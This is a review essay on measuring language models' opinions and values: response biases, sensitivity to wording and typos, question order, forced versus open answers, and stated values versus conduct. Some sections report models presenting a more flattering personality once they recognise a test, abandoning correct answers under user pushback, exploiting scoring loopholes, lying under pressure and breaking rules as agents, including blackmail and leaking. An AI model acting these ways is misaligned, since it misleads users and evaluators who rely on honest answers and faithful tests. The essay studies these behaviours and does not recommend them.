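In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) altered questions from a Pew panel survey to test language models for five human biases: acquiescence, the forbid/allow asymmetry, option-order effects, and the effects of adding a "don't know" option or a middle option. They also made supposedly harmless versions by changing random letters, swapping two letters within a word, or scrambling every letter except the first and last. This gave 2,578 pairs of questions.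 Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each version 50 times.

For each pair, the researchers counted how far the answers moved in the direction that the bias predicts. For the forbid/allow asymmetry, the measure is

$$\Delta = \text{"no" answers to "allow"} - \text{"yes" answers to "forbid"}$$

If a model says no to "allow" 35 times out of 50 and yes to "forbid" 25 times out of 50, $\Delta$ is 10. A model meets the first condition if its average $\Delta$ over all pairs is significantly above zero. It meets the second if its average $\Delta$ is near zero when only the spelling changes.

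No model's answers shifted in the human direction on all five biases, and every model's answers shifted significantly under at least some of the harmless changes. The largest Llama 2 base model came closest to the human pattern, but misspellings still changed its answers to the questions for three of the five biases.

Chat training made models less like people in both respects. Tjuatja and colleagues compared three Llama 2 base models with their chat versions, which had also gone through RLHF. The chat versions generally reacted less to changes that affect people's answers, especially those testing acquiescence and the forbid/allow asymmetry. They reacted more to harmless changes. In the 27 cases where both versions of a model shifted significantly, the chat version shifted more in 21, and its effects were 68% larger on average.

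People with firm opinions are less affected by wording, but the models showed no consistent link between how much their original answers varied and how much those answers changed when the questions were altered. A model's similarity to public opinion also did not predict how it reacted to altered questions. Two versions of GPT-3.5 resembled Pew's respondents almost equally well but reacted very differently to them.

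The researchers took the human effects from earlier studies rather than testing their own altered questions on people. Some of these questions also changed more than intended. In one forbid/allow pair, the first version asks whether voting is "a privilege that comes with responsibilities" and can be limited, while the second asks whether it is "a fundamental right" that should not be forbidden. Someone could answer these inconsistently because of the words "privilege" and "right", even if "forbid" had no effect. There were only 40 forbid/allow pairs, so a few like this could distort the average. The models are also several generations old.

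### Ten changes to World Values Survey questions

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, applied a similar test to newer models. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and seven smaller models with up to 8 billion parameters 62 questions from the World Values Survey. Each model answered each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of 11 altered forms, for a total of 167,400 interviews.

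To compare answers before and after a change, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution of answers is from another and is zero only if the two are identical:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of answers that option $i$ receives in the two versions. The table shows the percentage of questions with a divergence of zero, meaning that the change did not affect the distribution of answers.

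| Change | Average of nine models | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options reversed | 37% | 50% | 69% | 68% | 0% |
| "Don't know" removed | 54% | 73% | 76% | 81% | 11% |
| Middle option added or removed | 40% | 60% | 55% | 53% | 3% |
| Plea not to refuse added | 52% | 82% | 74% | 74% | 11% |
| Random wrong letters | 41% | 52% | 68% | 58% | 5% |
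| Letters swapped | 50% | 76% | 73% | 65% | 11% |
| Letters replaced by neighbouring keys | 40% | 58% | 66% | 60% | 0% |
| Synonyms | 50% | 58% | 60% | 71% | 13% |
| Paraphrase | 36% | 66% | 55% | 53% | 2% |
| Paraphrase and reversed options | 28% | 44% | 24% | 45% | 0% |

Rupprecht and colleagues expected the first four changes to affect people's answers and expected people to ignore the next five. On average, the models' answers stayed the same on 46% of questions under the first four changes and 44% under the next five. The models were therefore about as sensitive to the changes people were expected to ignore as to the others, so they did not meet the second condition.

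Zero divergence is a strict standard for a model whose answers vary anyway. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% would produce exactly the same counts in two batches of 25 only about 14% of the time, even if the question stayed the same. The smallest Llama models' answers varied a great deal when the same question was repeated, so their low figures are little evidence of how the changes affected them. This doesn't explain the results for Mistral 7B, whose answers hardly varied on ten-point scales. Typing errors changed its answers on 35% to 42% of all questions.

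The models consistently preferred options at the end of the list. When the order was reversed, all nine chose the answer that had been first more often once it was last. The increase was between 5% and 189% for eight of them, while Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often. The "don't know" option, which moved from last to first, shows the same tendency. Qwen 2.5 7B failed to give a substantive answer in 40% of interviews with the original order and 8% with the reversed one. Kang (2026) reports in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that a later version of the study covers 18 models and finds the bias in almost all of them.

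Rupprecht and colleagues expected the models to favour the first option, as readers tend to. The models favoured the last option instead, and the researchers compare this to people's answers in telephone surveys. But the usual explanation for listeners is lack of time, which doesn't apply to a model that can draw on the whole written list when it answers. If either preference would have counted as human-like, the result is weak evidence of a shared bias.

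The effect of a middle option was closer to the human pattern. On questions with four or five options, including a middle option moved the average answer towards the centre in all nine models. Removing "don't know" had no consistent effect, although people without an opinion tend to move to the middle when that option is missing.

### Giving people the same changes

The claim in both experiments that people ignore typing errors rests mainly on research about reading. But someone who can decipher a misspelled question might still answer it differently. Some of the errors were also severe. One of Rupprecht and colleagues' altered questions contains the phrase "indicete how important it ir wn your liae".

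Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested people and models on the same changes to task instructions. The task was to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it, so this is evidence about annotation more than surveys. Groups of ten Americans labelled each text under one of ten versions of the instructions, and five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters labelled it 100 times under each version. The researchers measured how far the labels under each altered version diverged from those under the original.

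When the instructions changed, people's labels diverged by 0.32 on average and the models' by 0.22. This doesn't show that people are more sensitive to the changes, because groups of ten people would differ noticeably even with identical instructions. How much the divergence varied from one change to another is more informative. People's divergence was similar whatever the change (a standard deviation of 0.03), while the models' depended heavily on it (0.14).

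Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than they affect models, but their significance tests suggest that people are still affected. Two of the eight tests of changes that the researchers had expected to be harmless showed a significant effect on people: reversed labels in the offensiveness task and misspelled labels in the emotion task. Six of the ten tests of changes expected to matter also showed a significant effect. The tests treat the texts as independent although each person labelled 20 of them, so some of the weaker results could be due to chance. Even so, checking whether a model reacts to a typing error more than people do is safer than assuming that people don't react at all.

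### A regularity in question order

The direction of an effect is a loose test, because a model that moves at random will move the right way half the time. Question order allows a stricter one. In Gallup's 1997 poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore, question order changed both men's honesty ratings. Yet the share of people who called one man honest and the other not was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. The QQ (quantum question) equality states that this share is the same in both orders. For any two yes/no questions A and B, it says that

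$$q = \big[P(A_{\text{yes}}, B_{\text{no}}) + P(A_{\text{no}}, B_{\text{yes}})\big] - \big[P(B_{\text{yes}}, A_{\text{no}}) + P(B_{\text{no}}, A_{\text{yes}})\big] = 0$$

where the first bracket is for people who answered A first and the second is for people who answered B first.

Kang shows that a simple habit of repeating answers is enough to produce the equality. The ratings in first place were 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of people repeat their first answer for the second man, and that everyone else answers the second question independently. Only the independent group can give two different answers. With Clinton first, the share who do so is

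$$(1-r)\,(0.50 \times 0.32 + 0.50 \times 0.68) = 0.50\,(1-r)$$

With Gore first, it is

$$(1-r)\,(0.68 \times 0.50 + 0.32 \times 0.50) = 0.50\,(1-r)$$

The two results are equal for any value of $r$, as long as $r$ is the same in both question orders. If $r$ is 0.56, both results are 22%, and the predicted ratings for the politician asked about second are 58% for Gore and 60% for Clinton. Gallup found 60% for Gore and 57% for Clinton. If 56% of people repeated their Clinton answer for Gore but only 30% repeated their Gore answer for Clinton, the two results would be 22% and 35%.

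However, repetition probably doesn't explain how most people answer. If it did, order effects would be larger when the two first-place ratings are further apart, but Kang cites a correlation of only 0.04 in human data. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) derived the equality from quantum probability, the mathematics physicists use when measuring something changes it. In the simplest version, an opinion is an arrow on a sheet of paper, and answering a question turns the arrow onto the line that represents the answer. The chance that the next answer differs depends only on the angle between the two questions' lines, which is the same in either order. Using this mathematics doesn't require assuming that quantum processes occur in the brain.

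Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, reported strong support for the equality in national surveys of 651 to 3,006 participants each. According to Inside Science, the study used 70 of these surveys and two laboratory experiments. As the theory predicts, the equality did not hold in a survey that put a third question between the two.

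In July 2026, Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old surveys, three were versions of these with the names changed, and five were new. Kang asked the model the first question and read the probabilities of its two possible answers. He then continued the conversation twice, once with each answer, and read the probabilities for the second question. He multiplied these by the probability of the corresponding first answer to get the four joint probabilities needed for each question order.

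The equality held to within 0.02 for five pairs and failed for 13. But for 17 of the 18 pairs, the model's answers were saturated, meaning that one answer had a probability above 99% in more than half of the readings. If every probability is either 0 or 1, the two answers in each order either always differ or never differ, so $q$ can only be −1, 0 or 1. A model that answers yes to everything would satisfy the equality. In one pair that satisfied it, the answers to the two questions always matched, but the share of yes answers was 39% in one order and zero in the other.

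The letters attached to the answers also affected the result. For a pair from a 1997 survey, $q$ was −0.56 with one assignment of A and B and +0.92 with the letters swapped. The swap changed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs that used letters. When the model was asked to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll, seven of the eight pairs tested were still saturated.

The audit therefore doesn't settle whether models share this regularity. The human equality describes a population with mixed opinions, whereas Kang tested one model that nearly always gave the same answer. Kang suggests combining several models or personas, which would come closer to a population, but violations in opposite directions could then cancel out in the average.

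### Flattering answers on a personality test

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire measuring extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion and stress). People generally see high scores on the first four traits as desirable and high neuroticism as undesirable. The researchers varied how many items the model saw at once, starting a new chat for each batch.

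When GPT-4 was given 20 questionnaire items at a time instead of one, its scores became more flattering on all of the Big Five personality traits. Conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale, and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile. Every model tested shifted in this direction, and larger and more recent models shifted more.

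Salecha and colleagues think models give more flattering answers about themselves when the prompt reveals that they are taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the questionnaire from five items more than 90% of the time. Even when GPT-4 saw only one item, telling it about the test had about the same effect as showing it five. The shift is therefore unlikely to come only from models keeping their answers consistent within a batch.

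Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, is another possible cause, because agreeing with "I get chores done right away" raises the conscientiousness score. The shift was 1.15 standard deviations when all items were worded positively and 0.54 when all were reversed, so wording affects its size. But the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, produced a shift of 1.22. If acquiescence were the main cause, that shift should have fallen between the other two.

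Salecha and colleagues report the models' shift in human standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another, not how much more flattering their answers become when they know they are taking a personality test. They didn't run the batch experiment on people, so their results show a bias in the same direction as people's but not whether it is larger or smaller.

A flattering personality profile alone is weaker evidence of response bias than a shift in answers. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 for people. Its extraversion score was close to the human average. Developers train chatbots to be careful and calm, so these answers may partly describe how the model really behaves.

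### Saying no and preferring inaction

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people and models on the same moral dilemmas. The first study in an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often preferred doing nothing to acting. This bias meets the first condition because people lean the same way, but its size differs.

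The researchers also asked about opposite courses of action. Suppose a model answers yes to "Should I report my colleague?" 60% of the time and yes to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" 20% of the time. Support for reporting is 60% on the first question and 80% on the second, where answering "no" counts as support. A consistent respondent would show the same support on both, so the 20-point gap reflects a preference for the word "no".

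404 Media reports that in dilemmas based on Reddit posts that ask "Am I in the wrong?", the average gap was 4.6 points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for four models. PsyPost reports that the models showed the bias across different prompts and kinds of dilemma, but people did not. In the earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o was an exception to the tendency to say no.

The answer to both "Am I in the wrong for doing this?" and "Am I in the wrong for not doing this?" can be no, since both choices may be acceptable. A model inclined to reassure people could therefore answer no to both without contradicting itself. This possibility makes the cause of the gap harder to identify, though it doesn't explain why people who judged the same dilemmas showed a much smaller one. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates four possible sources: the model's stance on the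 dilemma, the position of the answer, the word itself and the verdict it expresses.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for acquiescence, the human tendency to say yes, but found that models favoured "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Correcting these answers for human-style acquiescence would increase the error.

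Models can also fail the second condition in moral dilemmas. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" substantially changed models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up, because the presentation of the options influenced the results.

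### People and models on the same measure

Only Cheung et al. and Li et al. gave people and models the same material and scored both the same way. The table leaves out acquiescence in surveys, social desirability and the preference for the first or last option because the human and model figures for these come from different experiments. It also leaves out the QQ equality because saturated answers make the model's results uninformative.

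The last four rows show divergence in the offensiveness task. Changing "a, b, c, d" to "a, b, c or d" in the list of labels is a baseline, because it should barely affect anyone's answers. The human divergence of 0.31 for this change is therefore probably almost all sampling noise.

| Bias or change | People | Models | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between opposite versions of an everyday dilemma | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points | Cheung and colleagues |
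| Preference for inaction | present | stronger | Cheung and colleagues |
| "Or" added to the list of labels | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.10 | Li and colleagues |
| Labels reversed | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.48 | Li and colleagues |
| Labels misspelled | 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.51 | Li and colleagues |
| Number of labels changed | 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.57 | Li and colleagues |

Reversing the labels raised the divergence well above the baseline in every model but barely changed it in people. Noise can hide a modest human effect, so the true difference between models and people may be smaller than it looks. Omission bias is the table's best candidate for a shared bias, but the comparison doesn't include harmless changes to the same dilemmas, so it tests only the first condition.

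## Closed questions, open answers and conduct in language models

A researcher can test whether a language model favours alerting a doctor about a user's symptoms by making it choose yes or no, asking it to write a paragraph on the subject, or giving it a simulated patient and an email tool and seeing whether it writes to the doctor. Researchers have called the results of all three methods the model's values. But the option a model picks, the position it takes in free text and its conduct (what it does in a task) can differ from one another.

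If the model says yes to ten wordings of the yes/no question, the wording evidently matters little. But all ten versions share a format, so any bias from the format affects every answer, and averaging won't remove it. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in which Mistral 7B, a small open model, agreed with a political proposition in all ten versions of a multiple-choice question but disagreed with it in all ten versions of a writing task. A researcher who used only one of these formats would have found the model's answers perfectly consistent.

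### The political compass without the instruction to choose

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier papers in which researchers had given the test to language models. In ten of those papers, the researchers used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

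When the researchers left out that instruction, all ten models they tested often failed to pick an answer. Four never gave a valid one, and the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one 76% of the time. In 95 of the 100 invalid responses the researchers read, the model said it couldn't hold opinions. It argued both sides in 63 and refused to answer in only 6.

GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B then wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition, with an instruction to take a clear stance. The position a model took in most of these texts contradicted its usual multiple-choice answer on 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral. Both the multiple-choice and writing tasks required the models to take a side. The difference might have been larger if the models had been free to choose whether to take one.

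In every one of these reversals, the model agreed with the listed statement but disagreed with it in the essay. If more careful reasoning in the essays were the only cause, some reversals should have gone the other way. A general tendency to agree with listed statements, or to argue against them in essays, probably explains part of the change.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found large models fairly consistent across paraphrases, translations, related questions and the change from multiple choice to open answers. Their conclusion is more favourable than that of Röttger and colleagues, whose study design differed in several ways.

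Moore and colleagues mainly tested models with at least 34 billion parameters, whereas one of the two models in the earlier writing task had 7 billion. GPT-4 generated the study's questions, which included uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving and national parks. Models were much more consistent on these than on controversial topics. People in the human baseline answered only the closed questions, so the study can't show whether people are as consistent as models between closed and open answers.

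The two teams also scored consistency differently. Röttger and colleagues counted reversals, while Moore and colleagues averaged a measure of distance between answers, on which 0 means identical and about 0.46 means a complete reversal between two options. A model that reversed its answer on a third of the questions and gave identical answers to the rest would average

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.46 \approx 0.15$$

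For comparison, people who answered related questions about one topic averaged 0.29. The same behaviour can therefore look unstable in a count of reversals but fairly stable in an average. Scores also differed widely between topics, which the average doesn't show. Llama 3 scored close to 0 on related questions about women's rights but about 0.4, near the maximum, on those about euthanasia.

Researchers still use the Political Compass Test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on other political questionnaires. This agreement is a good reason to trust the direction of a model's questionnaire answers, but a weaker reason to expect the same leaning in an essay. The paper also concedes that fixed choices don't capture the full richness of open-ended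 answers.

### A number or a paragraph about human rights

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) compares models' ratings and written answers on the same scenarios. GPT-4.1 generated 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, for instance by requiring everyone to do three months of national service after finishing their education. The researchers translated these from English into seven other languages. Models either rated the government's action with only a number, from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), or explained in a paragraph whether it was acceptable. GPT-4.1 then placed each paragraph on the same five-point scale.

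Four graduate students averaged 2.86 on 20 of the English scenarios. Samway and colleagues report how far each model's average differed from the students', so adding that difference to 2.86 gives the model's average.

| Model | Rating | Paragraph | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.10 | 3.71 | +0.61 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.00 | 3.48 | +0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.90 | 3.33 | +0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.20 | 3.40 | +0.20 |
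| Qwen 3 235B | 3.15 | 3.33 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.00 | 3.16 | +0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.20 | 3.16 | −0.04 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 3.25 | 3.14 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.20 | 3.04 | −0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.95 | 2.63 | −0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 2.26 | −0.74 |

The average change is only 0.06 points because increases and decreases cancel, but the format changes how the models compare. Claude Sonnet 4, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 had the same average rating, yet in their written answers Claude rejected most restrictions while Mistral leaned towards accepting them.

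Some of the change may come from how the paragraphs were classified. Two people who classified 100 of them gave the same score only 56% of the time, though they were almost always within one point. General leniency in the judge can't explain why some written scores went up and others down, because it would raise them all. The paragraph prompt also asked for reasons and the rating prompt forbade them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of free text from the effect of giving reasons.

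None of the 11 models differed significantly from the students in its ratings, but nine did in the paragraphs they wrote. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model can look well calibrated in a constrained test and diverge from people in more natural use. The averages give this some support, since the paragraphs were 0.44 points from the students' mean and the ratings only 0.22. But the significance tests exaggerate the contrast. Mistral Medium 3 was further from the students in its ratings than in its paragraphs, yet only its paragraphs differed significantly, probably because the researchers collected five of them per scenario. The students wrote no paragraphs, and their own average ratings ranged from 2.10 to 3.60.

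The researchers compared the whole distribution of answers in each format across all eight languages, because very different sets of answers can have the same average. Llama 3.3's average, for example, changed by only 0.16 points in the English subset, but its two distributions matched poorly in every language. The two Qwen models' distributions matched well throughout. For Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, the match was worst in English, so poor matches aren't confined to languages in which models have had less training.

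### Can a questionnaire place a model on a cultural map?

Similar doubts apply to claims that a model has the values of a particular culture. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, and separately varied whether the model had to answer with a number or the text of an option. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

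If changing the layout shifts a model's answers by more than the typical distance between countries, results from a single layout can't show which country the model resembles, though they could still show that it is unlike all of them. Khan and colleagues also told models to answer as people from a given country would. Even with the better of two prompts, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from one another.

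The researchers then looked for values in models' decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters into pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models which letter they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating had the largest effect. For letters with a long-term or short-term outlook, it changed the average by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Khan and colleagues treat this as instability, but a person who has to justify a hiring decision may also decide differently, and perhaps better.

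They allow that stable values may exist in narrow circumstances, and they don't conclude that cultural evaluations are worthless. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, then asked how much of the earlier evidence holds up. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses ten survey questions to locate countries on two axes, survival to self-expression and traditional to secular values. The models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated this with 12 models, including Chinese ones and one trained for Arabic, using 30 versions of the instructions in three tones.

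Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and with the neutral tone all ten fell in its self-expression half. This matches the broad lean that earlier researchers had called Western. The models' exact positions were much less reliable. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries.

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated

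$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The noise is the variation in a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, plus the variation across prompts. The signal is the spread between models' average answers. The ratio of noise to signal was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

This ratio measures how well a survey distinguishes models from each other, not how well it distinguishes a model from a country. Suppose the models' averages on a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 0.2, each model's noise is 0.3, and two countries differ by 4 points. The ratio is 1.5, so the question fails the test, yet it could easily show which country the models are closer to. We would expect a high ratio if all models had much the same values. The 42% is therefore stronger evidence against ranking models by culture than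 against the claim that they lean the same way.

All 30 prompts also began by telling the model that it was a human being, usually an average or typical one, so the answers may show how a model imagines such a person rather than what it would favour as an assistant. All the prompts were in English, which could make that imagined person more Western. Two models have no position on the map because they refused some questions. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, never said whether homosexuality or abortion was justifiable. Those questions do much to separate cultures on the map, so leaving out models that refuse them may make the remaining models look more alike than they are.

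### Questionnaires against choices in everyday situations

People often describe values they don't act on, and researchers have looked for the same gap in models. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans two tests. (This is a different Huang from the lead author of *Collective Constitutional AI*.) The first test was a standard 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, in which respondents say how much they resemble the people in short descriptions. The second used 3,000 posts from Reddit forums where people ask for advice. For each post, two language models wrote possible actions expressing the ten values, and the researchers arranged these into questions with four options.

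In one post, a parent is upset that an ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend's house without discussing it first. The options are to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, focus on the boy's enjoyment of the day, or remind the ex-partner of family traditions.

For each respondent, the researchers compared how strongly the respondent's questionnaire answers favoured each value with how often the respondent chose actions expressing it. The average correlation was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Both correlations are weak, which is more interesting than the difference between them. That difference means little because each correlation rests on only ten values.

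Rewriting the instructions changed the questionnaire scores more than the choices in the scenarios. Across five versions, the typical variation was 9.3% of the average for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenarios. These figures don't show that a model's decisions are four times as stable as its self-descriptions, because the questionnaire has only a few items per value, whereas each value appeared as an option in about 6,000 scenario questions, enough for chance variation to largely cancel. Some of the questionnaire versions also changed the task. One asked how well a description fitted the model's "reasoning patterns", and another asked it to answer from "personal feelings or subjective experiences".

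Huang and colleagues call the values in the scenarios "enacted", but the model only picks one of four options, and nothing happens as a result. Choices in the scenarios may also reflect which advice is sensible. All ten models favoured the values in almost identical proportions (correlations of 0.99 or higher), and the models' average closely matched the average for people. Proposing a meeting about the boy's visit is reasonable advice whether someone cares most about security, kindness or tradition. If many of the options are like this, a weak correlation with the questionnaire doesn't show that anyone failed to act on their values.

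### Asking a model what it would do

A stronger test is to ask a model to predict its own behaviour and then measure that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this using nine behavioural tests on 12 model set-ups from six companies, including three frontier models run with and without reasoning. The tests cover discrimination, giving in to users, exploiting loopholes in scoring, lying under pressure and breaking rules while working as an agent.

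In the test on giving in to users, the model answers a factual question correctly and the user then objects. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model abandoned its correct answer in each school subject, and separately asked it to predict how often it would. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, so a model did well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it gave in more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which counts as a correlation of zero because a constant prediction doesn't distinguish riskier situations from safer ones.

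The table gives the average correlation over all tests and models. For the correlations of 0.24, 0.28 and 0.35, whoever made the prediction saw the exact test questions.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model says how often it would do this | 0.04 |
| The model says which of its values would win | 0.09 |
| The model says which of two situations would make it do this more | 0.22 |
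| The model predicts its own rate from the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model predicts the rate for capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The three question formats that only described the situation gave correlations of 0.04 to 0.22 between predicted and actual behaviour. Showing the model the exact questions improved its predictions, but they were no more accurate when it was asked about itself than when it was asked about AI agents in general. Other models' predictions about themselves fitted its behaviour better than its own predictions did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's self-description is mostly a general theory of how AI assistants behave. On tests where a high rate is harmful, asking about "you" instead of agents in general lowered the predicted rate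 by 15 percentage points.

Low correlations would prove little if all models behaved alike, because no model would have distinctive behaviour to report. This was nearly the case on the test of factual ability, where the researchers estimate that only 4% of the measurable variation was specific to a model. On some of the agent tests the figure was about 97%, so the low correlations there are stronger evidence of failure. But the failure is at a particular task, and a model could still correctly report that it seldom lies while failing to identify the situations in which it lies most.

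Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Several agent tests couldn't be used for the safest frontier models because they almost never broke a rule, which left almost no variation to predict.

### Does a forced choice reveal a preference or create one?

Developers train chatbots to sound even-handed, so a model's neutral answer may be a kind of social desirability bias. On this view, forcing a choice reveals a preference that the neutral answer masks. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used forced choices to argue that language models have coherent value systems of their own. According to that paper, GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others.

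Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries. When they added a midpoint meaning "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. The original researchers had calculated exchange rates between lives, but Khan and colleagues used average ratings, so the four-point result replicates the general finding but not the exact measurement.

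A model trained to be polite would give neutral answers whatever it preferred, so those answers alone don't show whether it has preferences. The consistency of forced choices is better evidence that they reflect something real. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies, and derived one ranking per model and subject. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. If the forced format had made the models guess, accuracy would have been about 50%.

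A consistent ranking can come from preferences too weak to matter. A model that always outputs its most probable answer will choose option A every time, whether the odds are 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, so its choices show which option it favors but not how strongly. The same happened with people in the Moral Machine when they had to choose between a man and a woman. Some had only a slight preference, which they rejected as a general rule.

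In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weak leanings help predict what models choose. They had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract, such as privacy against truthfulness, and then choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. This gave each model a stated ranking of the values and one based on its choices. When both tasks forced a choice, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and the researchers ranked the values using only its other answers. Correlations also rose markedly for other models. Answers that models gave only because they had to choose apparently obscured their firmer priorities.

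When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation between their stated values and their choices fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave so many that little remained to rank, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had no preferences. Still, a researcher can report a strong link or none, depending on where the model may abstain.

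*Strangers to Themselves* offers some support for forced-choice questions. On a test of harmful tool use under pressure, models asked directly mostly denied that they would do anything wrong, and their answers did not correlate with their behaviour. Making them choose which of two situations was riskier raised the correlation to 0.21, so the forced comparison recovered information that the direct question had suppressed. However, a direct question about AI agents in general gave a slightly higher correlation (0.26), which suggests that this information was not a private preference of the model.

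Forced choices therefore do detect a model's leanings, but they greatly overstate how strong those leanings are. They are still the relevant test for a system that must rank patients for a kidney, because it has no neutral option and even a slight leaning decides who gets the organ. They are little help in predicting what users will see from a chatbot that can reply that all lives count equally.

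### Is conduct the only thing that counts?

Models' answers do not always predict what they do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that its well-fitted rankings did not carry over into behaviour in the way it tested. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' play in economic games with predictions based on their answers to preference questions. The comparison covered only the last round, so planning ahead could not explain a difference. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

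For predicting whether an agent will lie to a customer, a test in which it can lie is clearly better evidence than a questionnaire. But conduct in one situation is a limited guide to conduct in another. Blandfort and Pawar had models act in newly generated scenarios that matched the descriptions of the original ones. Behaviour in the new scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the originals, below the 0.22 from asking models to compare two situations. The exception was a test of agents that might blackmail or leak information, where the correlation was 0.56.

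Conduct can also be hard to interpret. An agent that doesn't write to the doctor may have put the patient's privacy first, missed the symptoms or failed to work out how to use the email tool. Its explanation could help distinguish these cases, though the poor self-predictions are a reason to check it against further behaviour.

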